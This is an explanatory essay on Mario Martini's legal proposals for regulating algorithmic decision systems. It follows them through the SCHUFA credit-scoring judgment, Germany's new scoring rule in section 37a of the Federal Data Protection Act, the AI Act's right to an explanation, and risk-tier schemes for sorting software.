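# Mario Martini's "Blackbox Algorithmus" and German approaches to regulating AI

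## Mario Martini and the argument of "Blackbox Algorithmus"

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law who works mainly on how the state should deal with digital technology. His 400-page book *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019) argues for legal controls on software that makes, or helps others make, decisions about people, such as whether a bank grants a loan or whom an employer invites to an interview. An algorithm here is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out, and a black box is a decision system whose workings outsiders cannot follow. Martini credits the phrase "black box" to the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale, author of *The Black Box Society* (2015).

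When the book appeared, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018. It restricted fully automated decisions, meaning those made without a substantive human contribution. The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, followed in 2024. Martini wrote for legislators who already had the GDPR and were beginning to consider something like the AI Act.

### Career and collaborators

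Martini took a doctorate in Mainz with a thesis on environmental law. In 2006 he qualified for a professorship at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg with a study of how the state can use markets to steer who gets what. His later work draws on both subjects, borrowing from the law on dangerous technologies and often reasoning about incentives. After a professorship at Munich's Ludwig Maximilian University, he held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. In 2024 he became professor of law and digitalisation at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. According to the university's profile, *Prof. Mario Martini*, he has written more than 20 monographs.

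Martini did much of his work on algorithms at a second institution in Speyer, the German Research Institute for Public Administration (FÖV). He has headed its digitalisation programme since 2016, according to his publisher, Duncker & Humblot. In 2018 and 2019 he sat on the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that the federal government appointed to advise it on data and algorithms.

Three younger lawyers at the FÖV worked closely with Martini. Michael Kolain, who specialised in technology regulation and legal informatics, had been with the digitalisation programme from its start. He contributed heavily to the book, and its title page lists him and Jan Mysegades as collaborators. David Nink coordinated the programme for a time. His doctorate, supervised by Martini, examined the weaknesses of human judgement in court and how software might address them, and was published as *Justiz und Algorithmen*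 (2021). Jonas Botta worked on data protection and wrote his dissertation on e-learning platforms. The four published *Automatisch erlaubt?* (Martini, Botta et al., 2020), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation. They tested five uses of algorithms against German law: university admissions, student advising, predictive policing, criminal sentencing and detention, and companies' analysis of social-network data.

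### From essay to book

The argument began in a research project, "Algorithm Control in the Internet of Things", funded by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. Martini (2017) published the project's interim findings in the law journal *JuristenZeitung* as *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a challenge for the legal order") and announced a monograph for 2018. The monograph, *Blackbox Algorithmus*, appeared in 2019.

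In the same year the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) commissioned an expert opinion from Martini. *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Outlines of a control system for algorithm-based decision processes"; Martini, 2019) builds directly on the essay and the book. It adds criteria, which the essay had left to the legislature, for deciding which duties should apply to which systems. The opinion is dated 1 May 2019, five months before the Data Ethics Commission reported. Martini, who disclosed his seat on the Commission on the title page, was therefore advising a consumer federation and the government on the same question at the same time. Where the two documents agree, they are not two independent judgements.

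Martini later published an English version of the scheme in his chapter *Regulating Algorithms* (2020), in a Cambridge University Press volume edited by Martin Ebers and Susana Navas.

### What goes wrong

In the expert opinion, Martini explains that outsiders cannot see into these systems for two reasons, one technical and one legal. In deep learning, a program adjusts a large network of numerical weights to fit its training data, and nobody can easily trace how a given input led to a given output. The code of commercial software is also a trade secret, so a person turned down by a program cannot inspect it, even if the program itself is understandable.

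Secrecy is only part of the problem, so a law requiring companies to publish their code would not be enough to solve it. Martini rejects a general duty of that kind. Firms would lose their trade secrets, and publishing the code of a neural network would achieve little, because the code does not show the decision patterns the network has learned. The average consumer cannot understand even open-source software, which anyone may read.

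Opacity is one of three risks Martini describes in the 2017 essay, and it makes the other two harder to detect. He puts the concentration of market power and power over public opinion first. A platform with a lot of data predicts its customers' wishes well, which attracts more customers, who supply more data. In the worst case, the large data companies can keep competitors out, steer public debate and watch people closely.

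The remaining risk is discrimination. Profiling, the automated evaluation of personal data to assess or predict someone's traits or behaviour, uses correlations to apply group probabilities to individuals. Martini observes that teenagers eat a lot of chocolate and often have acne, but that this does not mean chocolate causes acne. Software can make the same kind of mistake about people. Someone in the Berlin district of Neukölln may get worse credit terms than an equally solvent person in Charlottenburg, and hiring software may more often screen out applicants whose first names it associates with unreliability. Because the system learns from an unequal society, it can reinforce that inequality.

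Martini documented these claims unevenly in 2017. The Neukölln example rests on a newspaper article. For the claim that online shops can quote Apple users a different price for the same product, he cites a *Wall Street Journal* report whose headline describes a different practice, a travel site steering Mac users towards more expensive hotels. Near the end of the essay, he concedes that fears of abuse were so far more common than actual violations of the law. His case rests less on proven harm than on the claim that, if harm occurred, the people affected would have no way of noticing it.

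### Why consent is not enough

Data protection law relies heavily on consent. A company explains what it will do with a person's data, and the person either agrees or doesn't use the service. Martini thinks consent is not enough, largely for economic reasons. Reading pages of terms takes time, while the service is useful immediately. So people click "agree", even when they sincerely say that they value their privacy. Researchers call this gap between stated values and behavior the privacy paradox. On this account, clicking is a fairly sensible response to the incentives, so better-informed consumers would probably do much the same. Even those who read everything would still not understand how the software works.

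A similar calculation discourages people from going to court. A person who suffers a minor loss because an algorithm treated them unfairly would face a long and uncertain lawsuit, so they usually don't sue, even though the suit would benefit everyone else subject to the system. Martini concludes that legislators should treat data protection partly as a collective good, and that public bodies should check both the consent forms and the software on people's behalf.

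Martini still wants people to be informed. He wants providers to mark the use of algorithms in sensitive fields with simple visual symbols, because people would not read another paragraph in the privacy notice. In the book he adds a "data protection traffic light" and a state-initiated foundation to test digital services for consumers. These measures would help people choose, but he shifts the main burden to the state.

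That conclusion needs further argument, because the failure of consent does not prove that public control will succeed. Martini points out that the state has limited capacity for supervision and that providers understand their own systems better than any inspector. Much of his scheme is meant to work around these two problems.

### Borrowing from older risk law

The book has five chapters. Martini opens with the role of algorithms in digital society and the need for regulation, and closes with a summary. The third chapter treats learning software as a risk technology and takes the "classic" administration of risk as a blueprint, and the fourth arranges the resulting legal tools along a time axis. His method is conservative in that he looks for what can be carried over from the way legislators have dealt with other products that are useful, dangerous and hard for a layperson to judge.

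Medicines are the clearest example. Patients cannot test a drug themselves, so the law requires approval before sale and a leaflet in the packet, and it makes the manufacturer liable for certain harms without proof of fault. Martini proposes a counterpart to each of these rules for the most sensitive software, including a "digital package leaflet" that would explain in simple language how a decision was made. Algorithmic trading, in which programs buy and sell securities at high speed, is a closer parallel to such software. Martini notes that financial law already requires it to be labelled, partly so that supervisors can do their job.

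The medicines analogy has a weak spot. A pill has the same composition on the day of approval and two years later, whereas software changes with every update, and a learning system may change through use. Martini sees this clearly. A court judgment against a discriminatory program, he writes, may concern a version that no longer exists by the time the judgment is final. He therefore spreads the controls over four points instead of relying on approval:

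- **Before use.** Providers would have to disclose that an algorithm is at work and give reasons for its results. In especially sensitive fields the software would also have to pass an official check, which Martini nicknames an "Algorithmen-TÜV" after the German inspectors who test cars for roadworthiness.
- **During use.** Operators would run a risk-management system and keep logs of what the program did. "Control algorithms" would search its results for suspicious patterns, such as a group that fares worse than others, a method that works even when nobody can read the code.
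- **Through self-regulation.** Providers would have to take a public position on a code of good conduct.
- **After harm.** Claimants would get an easier burden of proof, and consumer associations and competitors could take action against unlawful software. For applications that endanger life and limb, such as care robots, Martini considers liability without fault, with compulsory insurance behind it.

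Martini's proposals depend on one another. If a woman suspects that a program rejected her because of her sex, his liability rule would require her to present facts that make this more likely than not. The provider would then have to rebut the presumption, for instance by producing its logs. A provider that had kept no logs would struggle to do this, so the liability rule gives companies a reason to obey the logging rule even without inspections.

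Martini argues that these duties should increase with the danger to people's rights and with the size and reach of the company, so not every program would face all of them. He later developed the first criterion into fundamental-rights sensitivity. He warns that start-ups in particular need room to experiment.

### The Algorithmic Responsibility Codex

The proposal for self-regulation best shows Martini's view of ethics codes. By 2017, voluntary commitments were a familiar response to complaints about technology companies. Martini argues that companies often use them as a fig leaf, making a promise for the publicity and putting little effort behind it. His example is the European Commission's attempt to get Facebook to deal properly with defamatory and racist posts through self-regulation. He wants self-regulation "with teeth" instead.

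Martini found the model in German company law. A commission of private experts drafts the Corporate Governance Code, a set of recommendations on how to run a listed company. The recommendations are not binding, but the Stock Corporation Act requires listed companies to declare every year whether they follow them, and to say which ones they have not followed and why. Lawyers call this "comply or explain".

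The Algorithmic Responsibility Codex would apply the same approach to software. Ideally, a government commission with elected representatives of different groups would write the recommendations. Suppose it recommended that providers of hiring software test their results for discrimination every six months (an invented example, since Martini does not draft the text). A provider could run the tests and declare that it complies, or it could lawfully decline and publish its reasons. If it declared compliance but skipped the tests, Martini thinks the false statement should count as unfair competition. He also suggests, somewhat tentatively, that a missing or false declaration should bring a fine. The duty to make a declaration would apply only above a threshold of risk and influence, and it would cover foreign companies that serve the German market.

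The law would therefore require companies to be open about their conduct without dictating the conduct itself. This is an intelligent way to use the industry's own knowledge, and it answers the fig-leaf complaint, because a company could no longer take credit for a promise it does not keep. It is less certain to change much else. The corporate version is aimed at shareholders and investors, who have money at stake, whereas the software version relies on a loss of reputation among consumers, who by Martini's own account do not read what companies show them. Consumer associations, journalists and rival firms might read the declarations for them, and Martini wants to give two of these groups stronger legal tools anyway. Still, a provider with a dominant product could explain its non-compliance every year and lose very few customers.

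That is a good reason to read the Codex as a supplement to the binding duties, as Martini seems to have come to present it. Self-regulation is third of the four points in the essay, but he moved it to the end in the expert opinion and the English chapter, after liability and legal protection.

### Reception

A German newspaper reviewer discussed *Blackbox Algorithmus* together with *Hello World*, the mathematician Hannah Fry's popular account of what algorithms get wrong. The reviewer found many good proposals in Martini's book for the regulation that Fry's examples seemed to call for, and raised no objections.

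Academic comment on the English chapter was brief. De Elizalde (2022), in *Martin Ebers and Susana Navas (eds) Algorithms and Law*, gave it one sentence, which names the three risks and notes that Martini proposes legislation against them. De Elizalde grouped it with the volume's introductory chapters, calling them "rich in appealing questions". According to de Elizalde, lawyers had seriously discussed legal personality for robots and whether AI needed an entirely new legal framework a few years earlier, but by 2022 most had come to think that existing law could cope, with changes. Martini had worked on that assumption since 2017. The sharper disagreements concern his particular proposals, beginning with what a person may learn about a credit score or a rejected job application.

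## Credit scores and job applications: what people may know and contest

A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, by Huertas, describes SCHUFA as the country's largest credit agency, a private company with data on more than 68 million people. It supplies lenders with scores. Scoring is a form of profiling that produces a number, in this case the estimated probability that a person will repay a loan. SCHUFA puts the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group has.

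The woman is identified only as OQ in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that the lender had made the decision. But the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation.

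In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020 because it had not been shown that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score by itself counts as an automated decision.

### Whether a score is a decision

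Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can state her view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Companies that make such decisions must also give people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

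In his 2017 essay, Martini read Article 22 narrowly, arguing that a credit rating only prepares a decision and is not yet one itself. In his view, the article covers a score only if it leads to a decision with no human in between. On this reading, SCHUFA was right, and OQ could not use Article 22 to obtain the logic of her score from the agency.

In December 2023 the Court disagreed. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. In the central passage, quoted by the law firm Michalsons, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had warned that any other answer would leave people like OQ without protection.

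Martini's reading still holds when a lender treats the score as one document among many, because the score then only prepares a decision. But lenders generally ask for a score in order to rely on it, so the Court's exception covers much of a credit agency's ordinary business.

In a footnote, Martini also argued that section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) breached EU law. This section allowed companies to use scores if the data were demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method. Germany may legislate in this field only where the GDPR leaves room. Article 22 allows national laws on automated decisions, but Martini did not consider a score a decision. He also thought Germany could not rely on the GDPR's provision for tasks in the public interest. He granted that scoring helps the whole economy run smoothly, but argued that if this were enough, almost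 any data processing would qualify.

Martini did better on this point. The Court had serious doubts about section 31. According to a commentary from the legal publisher R&W (2024), these doubts were justified because the GDPR contains no opening clause for scoring. The Court left the final decision to the court in Wiesbaden, where the case was still open in February 2024, according to the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024).

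Martini was probably right about section 31, but the Court had rejected one of his premises, that a score can never be a decision. Under that premise, Article 22 would give Germany no power to write its own scoring law. Because the Court held that a score can be a decision, Germany may authorise scoring as long as it protects the people concerned. R&W urged the legislature to do so.

### The German scoring rule since November 2026

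The first attempt, a 2024 bill, lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term (Blasek, 2025). The Bundestag passed a new version on 17 April 2026 as part of an Act on consumer credit, and a new section 37a replaced section 31 on 20 November 2026. The text is in the legal affairs committee's recommendation, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (Bundestag, 2026).

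Section 37a relies on the exception in Article 22 for national laws. It covers both creating and using a score, whereas the Wiesbaden court had objected that section 31 dealt only with use. Companies may not score minors, and they may not base a score on a person's name, age, sex or address, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or specially protected data such as data on health or ethnic origin. The data they do use must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method.

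The ban on addresses settles Martini's example of the borrower from Neukölln. Section 31 had only prohibited scores calculated from address data alone.

OQ would now receive much more information from SCHUFA. On request, whoever creates a score must disclose the personal data and criteria used, the weight of those that influenced the score most, how much a lender can infer from it, and who has received it. The company must store this information for a year. The committee expected the rule to affect about a dozen companies. Businesses had told the legislature that they already answered such requests and that the main change was the storage period, because some had kept the data for a much shorter time. A person can also contest a decision based on a score, state her own view and have a human decide.

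Bitkom (2026), the association of German digital companies, thinks the rule goes too far. It objected that a complete ban on using address and account data endangers established methods of preventing fraud, and that the Court had dealt only with scores from outside agencies. In Bavaria, the Free Voters raised the opposite concern in a motion (Bayerischer Landtag, *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*) calling for an early review of the rule, including whether companies should have to inform people without being asked.

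The opposition party AfD objected in committee that explicit consent is still an exception under Article 22, so a borrower who wants better terms will simply agree to the use of the forbidden data. Section 37a is unclear on whether consent lifts the prohibitions, so that is a question for the courts. If consent does lift them, Martini's objection to relying on consent applies here too.

SCHUFA also introduced a reformed score in March 2026. Logan had written in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* that the new score would be simpler, more transparent and available to people online.

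### When a human has the last word

Much of the software that affects people only sorts or recommends, and a human then makes what lawyers call a partly automated decision. The GDPR's special duties to disclose the use of an algorithm and its logic largely do not apply to such decisions, because the duties refer back to Article 22, which covers fully automated ones. A decision still counts as fully automated if a human merely signs off the computer's result, but not if the human makes a real contribution. In the 2019 expert opinion, Martini calls the limited reach of the disclosure duties a noticeable gap and points out that financial law is stricter. A trading program falls under the special rules for algorithms even if it only determines that a human should process an order further, within limits.

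Martini and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their 2020 Bertelsmann study and asked the EU to close the gap soon. According to the study's foreword, it was legally difficult to distinguish making a decision from supporting one in almost all of the five cases.

Martini would not extend the ban in Article 22 to decisions that rest "predominantly" on automated processing. He sees the appeal for consumers but thinks a wider ban would be too crude. A bank that uses a score sensibly, alongside other evidence, does nothing that the law should forbid. He prefers to allow such software and attach duties to its use.

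Martini first proposes a duty of disclosure, which he drafts as an addition to the GDPR. It would apply to software with high fundamental-rights sensitivity, meaning software that can deeply affect constitutionally protected rights. Anyone using such software would have to say so and explain its logic and intended effects. The duty would cover loans granted on the basis of a score and a social network that sorts its users into personality types. The notice might grade a system by its sensitivity, much as a label grades a refrigerator by its energy use.

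The legal scholar Erich Schweighofer, the computer scientist Christoph Sorge and their co-authors examined the idea in a 2018 report on algorithmic decisions. According to Martini, they agreed that the duty to label should be broader than it is, but criticised the design of its content. That content is hard to design because a symbol only shows a loan applicant that software was involved, which she probably assumed anyway. A useful label has to lead her to more specific information, but the more specific it becomes, the more it resembles a privacy notice, which few people read.

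The second duty concerns quality and does not depend on people reading any information. Martini wanted operators to be able to prove a statistically valid connection between their input data and their conclusions, and to state how uncertain those conclusions are. Section 31 already required a scientifically recognised method for scores. He approved of this requirement, though he thought Germany had no power to enact it. But the German legislature never defined what makes a method valid. He wanted the legislature, or preferably the EU, to do so and to extend the requirement to all profiling. Section 37a repeats the old wording for scores without defining it.

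### Reasons for an individual decision

A person who receives general information about a program still does not know why it rejected her. In 2019 Martini argued that the GDPR contains no general duty to explain an individual decision. One of its recitals (non-binding explanations at the front of an EU law) does mention a right to an explanation "of the decision reached after such assessment". He took this to mean that a company must explain a decision only after the person has stated her own view, and that it then only has to show how it dealt with her objections.

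Martini wanted legislators to create a limited duty to give reasons. Private parties ordinarily owe each other no explanation. A landlord may choose a tenant without saying why, and even the AGG, Germany's main anti-discrimination statute for private dealings, does not strictly require reasons. Martini justifies an exception for software on the grounds that it tends to treat correlations as causes, which can lead to errors a human would not make. When a sensitive decision carries this risk, he thinks the company should explain the result, whether the software decided alone or assisted a human. Neural networks make such explanations difficult, but Martini argues in the 2017 essay that technical difficulty does not make a legal duty impossible.

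The Court went further than Martini had thought the GDPR allowed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the right of access in Article 15 includes a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. The Court also held that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can usefully state their view or contest it, which reverses the order Martini had read into the recital.

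The judgment covers automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which since the SCHUFA judgment include decisive credit scores. Martini's description of the GDPR still holds for partly automated decisions, but Article 86 of the AI Act now addresses many of them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those used to check creditworthiness or select job applicants, even if a human makes the decision. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

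This right is close to what Martini asked for, but it has one weakness in a case like OQ's. It applies against the organisation that uses the system, so she would have to ask the lender, who may know little more than the score. She would still need section 37a to get the rest of the information from the agency.

Trade secrets limit all these rights. For Martini, the duty to give reasons ends where it would expose source code or other business secrets to the public, or reveal personal data about the comparison group. He would let authorities and courts examine such material in confidence ("in camera"). The Court took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. Unlike in Martini's proposal, the authority or court may decide that the person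 should see the material. National law cannot rule out such disclosure in advance.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Suppose an online shop notices that a customer moves her mouse slowly and concludes that she is dissatisfied. She may just be tired or have a slow computer, in which case the conclusion is wrong even though the mouse data are correct. According to Martini, the GDPR gives her little help, because her right of access covers mainly the data that went into the analysis and her right to correction does not extend to the opinion the shop formed from it.

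The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences to fill this gap. A company would have to explain why it needs certain data to draw a conclusion about a person, why the conclusion matters for the decision, and whether its methods are reliable. The person could then challenge conclusions that nobody can verify or that are often wrong.

Martini rejects this right. German law protects a person's control over her own image, words and name, but gives nobody a right to be seen by others in a particular way. It lets people force others to stop repeating a damaging opinion, but not to retract it. An assessment is partly a value judgment, so a court could not simply declare it true or false. An enforceable right would also conflict with trade secrets and with a company's freedom to decide whom it deals with. Martini thinks the validity of the model's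 assumptions is more important, and that a supervisory authority can judge this better than a customer disputing her own profile with a company.

He is right that one customer can rarely show that a model is flawed. Even OpenSCHUFA, a campaign that collected credit reports from volunteers to examine the score from outside, soon reached its limits because it had too little data and too narrow a range of people. But official review of the model does not solve the customer's problem, because a model can be valid on average and still be wrong about her. OQ's case also gives little reason to rely on the authority. The commissioner took 20 months to handle her complaint and found nothing to object to, and the law changed because she was able to sue.

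Section 37a falls between the two positions. People receive the score itself and can contest a decision based on it, but they have no separate claim to a correct score.

### Hours worked as a disguised disadvantage

People affected by hiring and promotion decisions face a further difficulty, because a program can disadvantage a group without using any data about who belongs to it. Martini gives the example of software that learns to rate employees and begins to reward long hours because they go together with the rating "outstanding". This disadvantages women, who work part-time far more often than men, frequently because they look after relatives or children.

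In an invented example, a company employs 100 men, 10 of them part-time, and 100 women, 50 of them part-time. Its software gives the top rating to one in five full-time employees and to no part-time employees. The top rating therefore goes to 18 men and 10 women, although the software has no information about anyone's sex and treats all full-time employees alike. If the company then trains its hiring software on these ratings, that software will favor applicants who resemble the 28 top-rated employees.

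Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule looks neutral but burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. Deleting a field from the database does not prevent it. Section 37a does not prevent it either, because it keeps a person's sex out of a score but not the working hours that partly stand in for it. Requiring statistical validity would not help much, since hours may predict the old ratings very well. Martini therefore demands that a criterion be legally acceptable as well as relevant.

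Martini would start with the training data, which operators should have to select and check to prevent discrimination. They might use standardised data sets or confine certain key data to their original context. He also wants operators to keep testing the results once the software is in use. He takes this model from pollution law, under which a plant operator's duties continue after the permit is granted.

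The AGG already applies to employment, whether a human or a program makes the selection. Outside work, education and social benefits, it applies mainly to everyday mass transactions and insurance, so a loan tailored to an individual borrower is less clearly covered. Martini suggests extending the statute's list of covered areas to include all unequal treatment that results from algorithmic data analysis or an automated decision.

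Martini then hesitates, because the AGG has a history of abusive claims. "AGG hoppers" apply for jobs they do not want and sue for compensation when they are rejected. As an alternative, he would add only particularly sensitive areas, such as consumer contracts based on a score, or individual risky techniques such as facial recognition. This narrower version seems better, though less because of abuse than because the broad version would prohibit unequal treatment by a program even where the same treatment by a human is lawful. Martini does not explain why the method should matter so much in areas where little is at stake.

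The Bertelsmann study does not test hiring software. Its closest case is companies' analysis of customers' social-network data. Martini and colleagues conclude that a company may in principle analyse what people have obviously made public themselves, but may analyse other data only with their consent or if its interest outweighs theirs. Section 37a is stricter for scores and excludes social-network data from them. Its wording refers to any contract, not just credit, so it may also apply to software that predicts how an applicant will behave in a job.

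### Who has to prove what

A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to prove it with information that the employer holds. The proposed remedy would ease her burden of proof and let the employer use its logs to rebut the presumption against it. This follows the law on medical errors and defective products, where the injured party also cannot see what went wrong. Martini notes that the Federal Labour Court already applies a similar standard under the AGG. The employer could also show that it supervised the software properly. It might have to either reveal parts of the code to the court in confidence or accept liability.

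Logging everything is expensive, especially for software that learns or runs on many connected machines. In 2019 Martini therefore proposed a second version for uses that are not highly sensitive. Companies could decide how much to record, but once a claimant presented indications of unlawful processing, a company with inadequate logs would bear the risk that nobody could establish what had happened. Companies would then keep good records where they expected expensive claims and record less elsewhere.

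Both versions depend on the claimant having some indications to begin with, and a job applicant has fewer than a patient, who knows that the operation left her ill. The applicant knows only that she did not get the job, and only someone who can see all the results would notice a pattern like 18 men and 10 women. Article 86 may give her the main elements of the decision about her, but not those of the decisions about other applicants.

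## Sorting systems by risk: from Martini's tiers to the EU AI Act

Rejected applicants can rarely detect discrimination themselves, so some duties must apply to operators before anyone complains. But testing, logging and outside audits cost money, and most software never harms anyone, so a legislature has to decide which programs these duties should cover. In the 2019 expert opinion, Martini counts this among the most important and difficult tasks in regulating algorithms.

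### Rights on both sides

Martini begins with the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which both oblige the state to protect human dignity. He derives from this a state duty to protect people's control over their personal data and their right to equal treatment, even when the threat comes from a private company. The duty becomes stronger when software also affects other rights, such as life and health, freedom of expression or the choice of an occupation.

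Fundamental rights do not usually bind private companies directly, and companies have such rights themselves. A law that requires a firm to get approval before selling a program restricts the firm's property rights and its freedom to do business. The legislature has to reconcile these rights with those of the people the software affects, so that each side keeps as much freedom as possible. Martini therefore wants companies' duties to increase with the danger to people's rights. Requiring official approval may be justified for the software in a care robot, which can injure a patient, but would be hard to justify for film recommendations.

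Martini takes a further criterion from a 2018 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court on football stadium bans. The Court held that a private party may owe people equal treatment if it has the power to shut them out of important parts of social life. He applies this to the largest credit agencies. A person with a bad SCHUFA score will struggle to open a bank account or rent a flat, even if the agency has confused her with someone of the same name. He sees less need for regulation where consumers can choose among many equivalent services. He would not make this criterion the only legal test, because neither a company nor an authority could reliably predict the result.

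### Why counting is not enough

A fixed number would be easier to apply, such as the GDPR's exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees, which need not keep a register of their data processing unless the processing is risky. Martini objects that the size of a firm's workforce shows how many people would lose their jobs if it closed, but very little about the data it processes. Turnover, which competition law uses, has a similar weakness. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that exploited Facebook data for political campaigns, threatened the privacy of a great many people without billions in revenue. Martini would use turnover mainly to spare small firms.

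The number of people affected is a better guide, and Martini accepts it as one indicator among several. French law already imposes extra duties on platforms with more than five million visitors a month. But a calculator app can have millions of users without endangering their rights, while a robot that transports chemicals can be far more dangerous even if only 80 are in use.

Martini therefore defines risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. This changes the result, as some invented figures show. If ten million people use the calculator and each has a one-in-a-million chance of losing one euro, the expected loss is ten euros. If each of the 80 robots has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a million euros of damage, the expected loss is 800,000 euros.

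Decision software rarely allows such a calculation, because nobody knows how much harm an unfair rejection does and a new program has no accident record. Martini accepts that the assessment must include value judgments. An authority could rate the probability and severity of harm, combine the two ratings and compare the result with thresholds set by the legislature. Discrimination and harm that is hard to reverse, such as identity theft, would weigh heavily. The formula mostly organizes these judgments, and two careful officials could still disagree about the same program.

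### A hiring program in Martini's tiers

In another invented example, most large employers in one industry use the same program to rank job applicants from their CVs and recorded interviews.

The legislature would first list harmless uses that need no additional control. The hiring program would not be on the list, because Martini names the selection of applicants as a field that may need stricter rules. The other fields he names include credit scoring, essential insurance, facial recognition and autonomous driving.

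A public body would then grade the fundamental-rights sensitivity of typical software uses as high, considerable or low. Martini wants to develop the GDPR's impact assessment, in which an organisation examines the dangers of its own data processing, into a tool for this grading. The hiring program would probably be graded high because it can discriminate and because an applicant it rejects may face it again at the next employer. Martini similarly argues that interview software such as HireVue is in a position like a credit agency's when it largely controls hiring in part of the labour market.

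The operator could then seek a lower grade. It might anonymise or pseudonymise much of the data, train the program on synthetic data, or avoid using specially protected information such as health data. Voluntary openness would also count, such as publishing anonymised comparison groups or checking the data for discrimination more often than the law required. The operator would have to show that these measures had reduced the risk, and the lower grade would take effect only once the supervisory authority confirmed it. Companies that deliberately or recklessly understated their risk would face penalties.

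A company's duties depend on the final grade. If the grade remained high, the company might have to undergo certification or an external audit, give the authority permanent access through a technical interface, and explain individual results. If the grade was low, the company might not have to keep logs, provide an interface or publish its impact assessment. Martini gives no such examples for the middle grade when he describes the tiers. A table at the end of the opinion matches duties to typical uses, but he calls its ratings provisional and says the table illustrates a method.

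The possibility of a lower grade is a clever incentive for companies to make their products safer. But most of the technical measures protect privacy, and the main danger of a hiring program is unfair selection. A program that uses pseudonyms can still reject women who have worked part-time. Deleting sensitive data can even make discrimination harder to find, because a tester needs to know who belongs to which group. An authority would have to check whether a measure reduces the particular risk that led to the program's high grade.

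### Who may write the lists

Software changes faster than statutes, so Martini wants the legislature to settle the essential questions and leave the details to the government. German environmental law already works this way. One government regulation lists the industrial plants that need a permit, and another has 57 annexes with requirements for different kinds of waste water, from household sewage to wool-washing water.

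Martini considers it unconstitutional to give the task to a commission of technical and ethical experts if its decisions are binding, because only bodies with a democratic mandate may make law. Experts may advise, and the legislature may refer to the existing version of a private technical standard, whose content it knows, but it may not adopt all future versions in advance. In the EU, the European Commission could fill in details through delegated acts, which supplement a law within limits that the law sets.

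### Five levels and a matrix

The Data Ethics Commission presented its report, the *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission*, on 23 October 2019, with 75 recommendations. The commission measures a system's criticality by combining the probability and severity of harm. Severity includes damage to society beyond the sum of individual losses. Probability depends partly on the software's role in the decision and on whether its effects can be undone.

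Nine months earlier, the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had written an opinion, *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019), for vzbv, the federation that also commissioned Martini's. They place each system on a matrix. One axis shows the potential harm from wrong results, and the other shows how easily a person can get a second assessment, from a competitor or through an appeal to a human. A shop's product recommendations do little harm, and a customer can go to another shop. Tax offices have no competitors, but a taxpayer can object to an automated assessment and have an official review it.

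Their example of airline seating shows why harm to individuals is not a sufficient measure of risk. According to a passenger survey, 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay to sit with their group were separated from it, compared with an average of 18%. This is an annoyance for each passenger, but the Royal Aeronautical Society found that separated families move towards each other in an evacuation, sometimes against the flow, and can slow everyone's escape. A risk rating of the seating software based only on passenger complaints would therefore have been too low.

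Both schemes have five steps. They use different criteria, so the rows below show the order of the steps and do not equate them.

| Step | Data Ethics Commission | Krafft and Zweig |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Level 1, little or no potential for harm: no special measures | Class 0: no standing duties, but tests if someone suspects harm |
| Second | Level 2, some potential: for example transparency duties, a published impact assessment and later checks | Class 1: an interface for testing the system from outside, and a description of its role in the decision |
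| Third | Level 3, regular or clear potential: possibly prior approval as well | Class 2: a full description of the input data, and quality claims that others can verify |
| Fourth | Level 4, serious potential: also stricter transparency, and possibly a live interface for the supervisor | Class 3: experts must be able to follow and check everything in a reasonable time |
| Highest | Level 5, unacceptable potential: a full or partial ban | Class 4: no learning system, unless its overall benefit is provably large enough |

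At level 4, transparency can extend to publishing the factors in a calculation, their weights, the underlying data and the decision model. This goes further than Martini, who wanted to keep such secrets between the company and the authorities or courts. Both of these schemes also include a class of forbidden systems, which Martini's three grades do not. Krafft and Zweig give the example of a Chinese "citizen score", which, as people then expected it to work, would reward or punish people for their behaviour throughout their lives.

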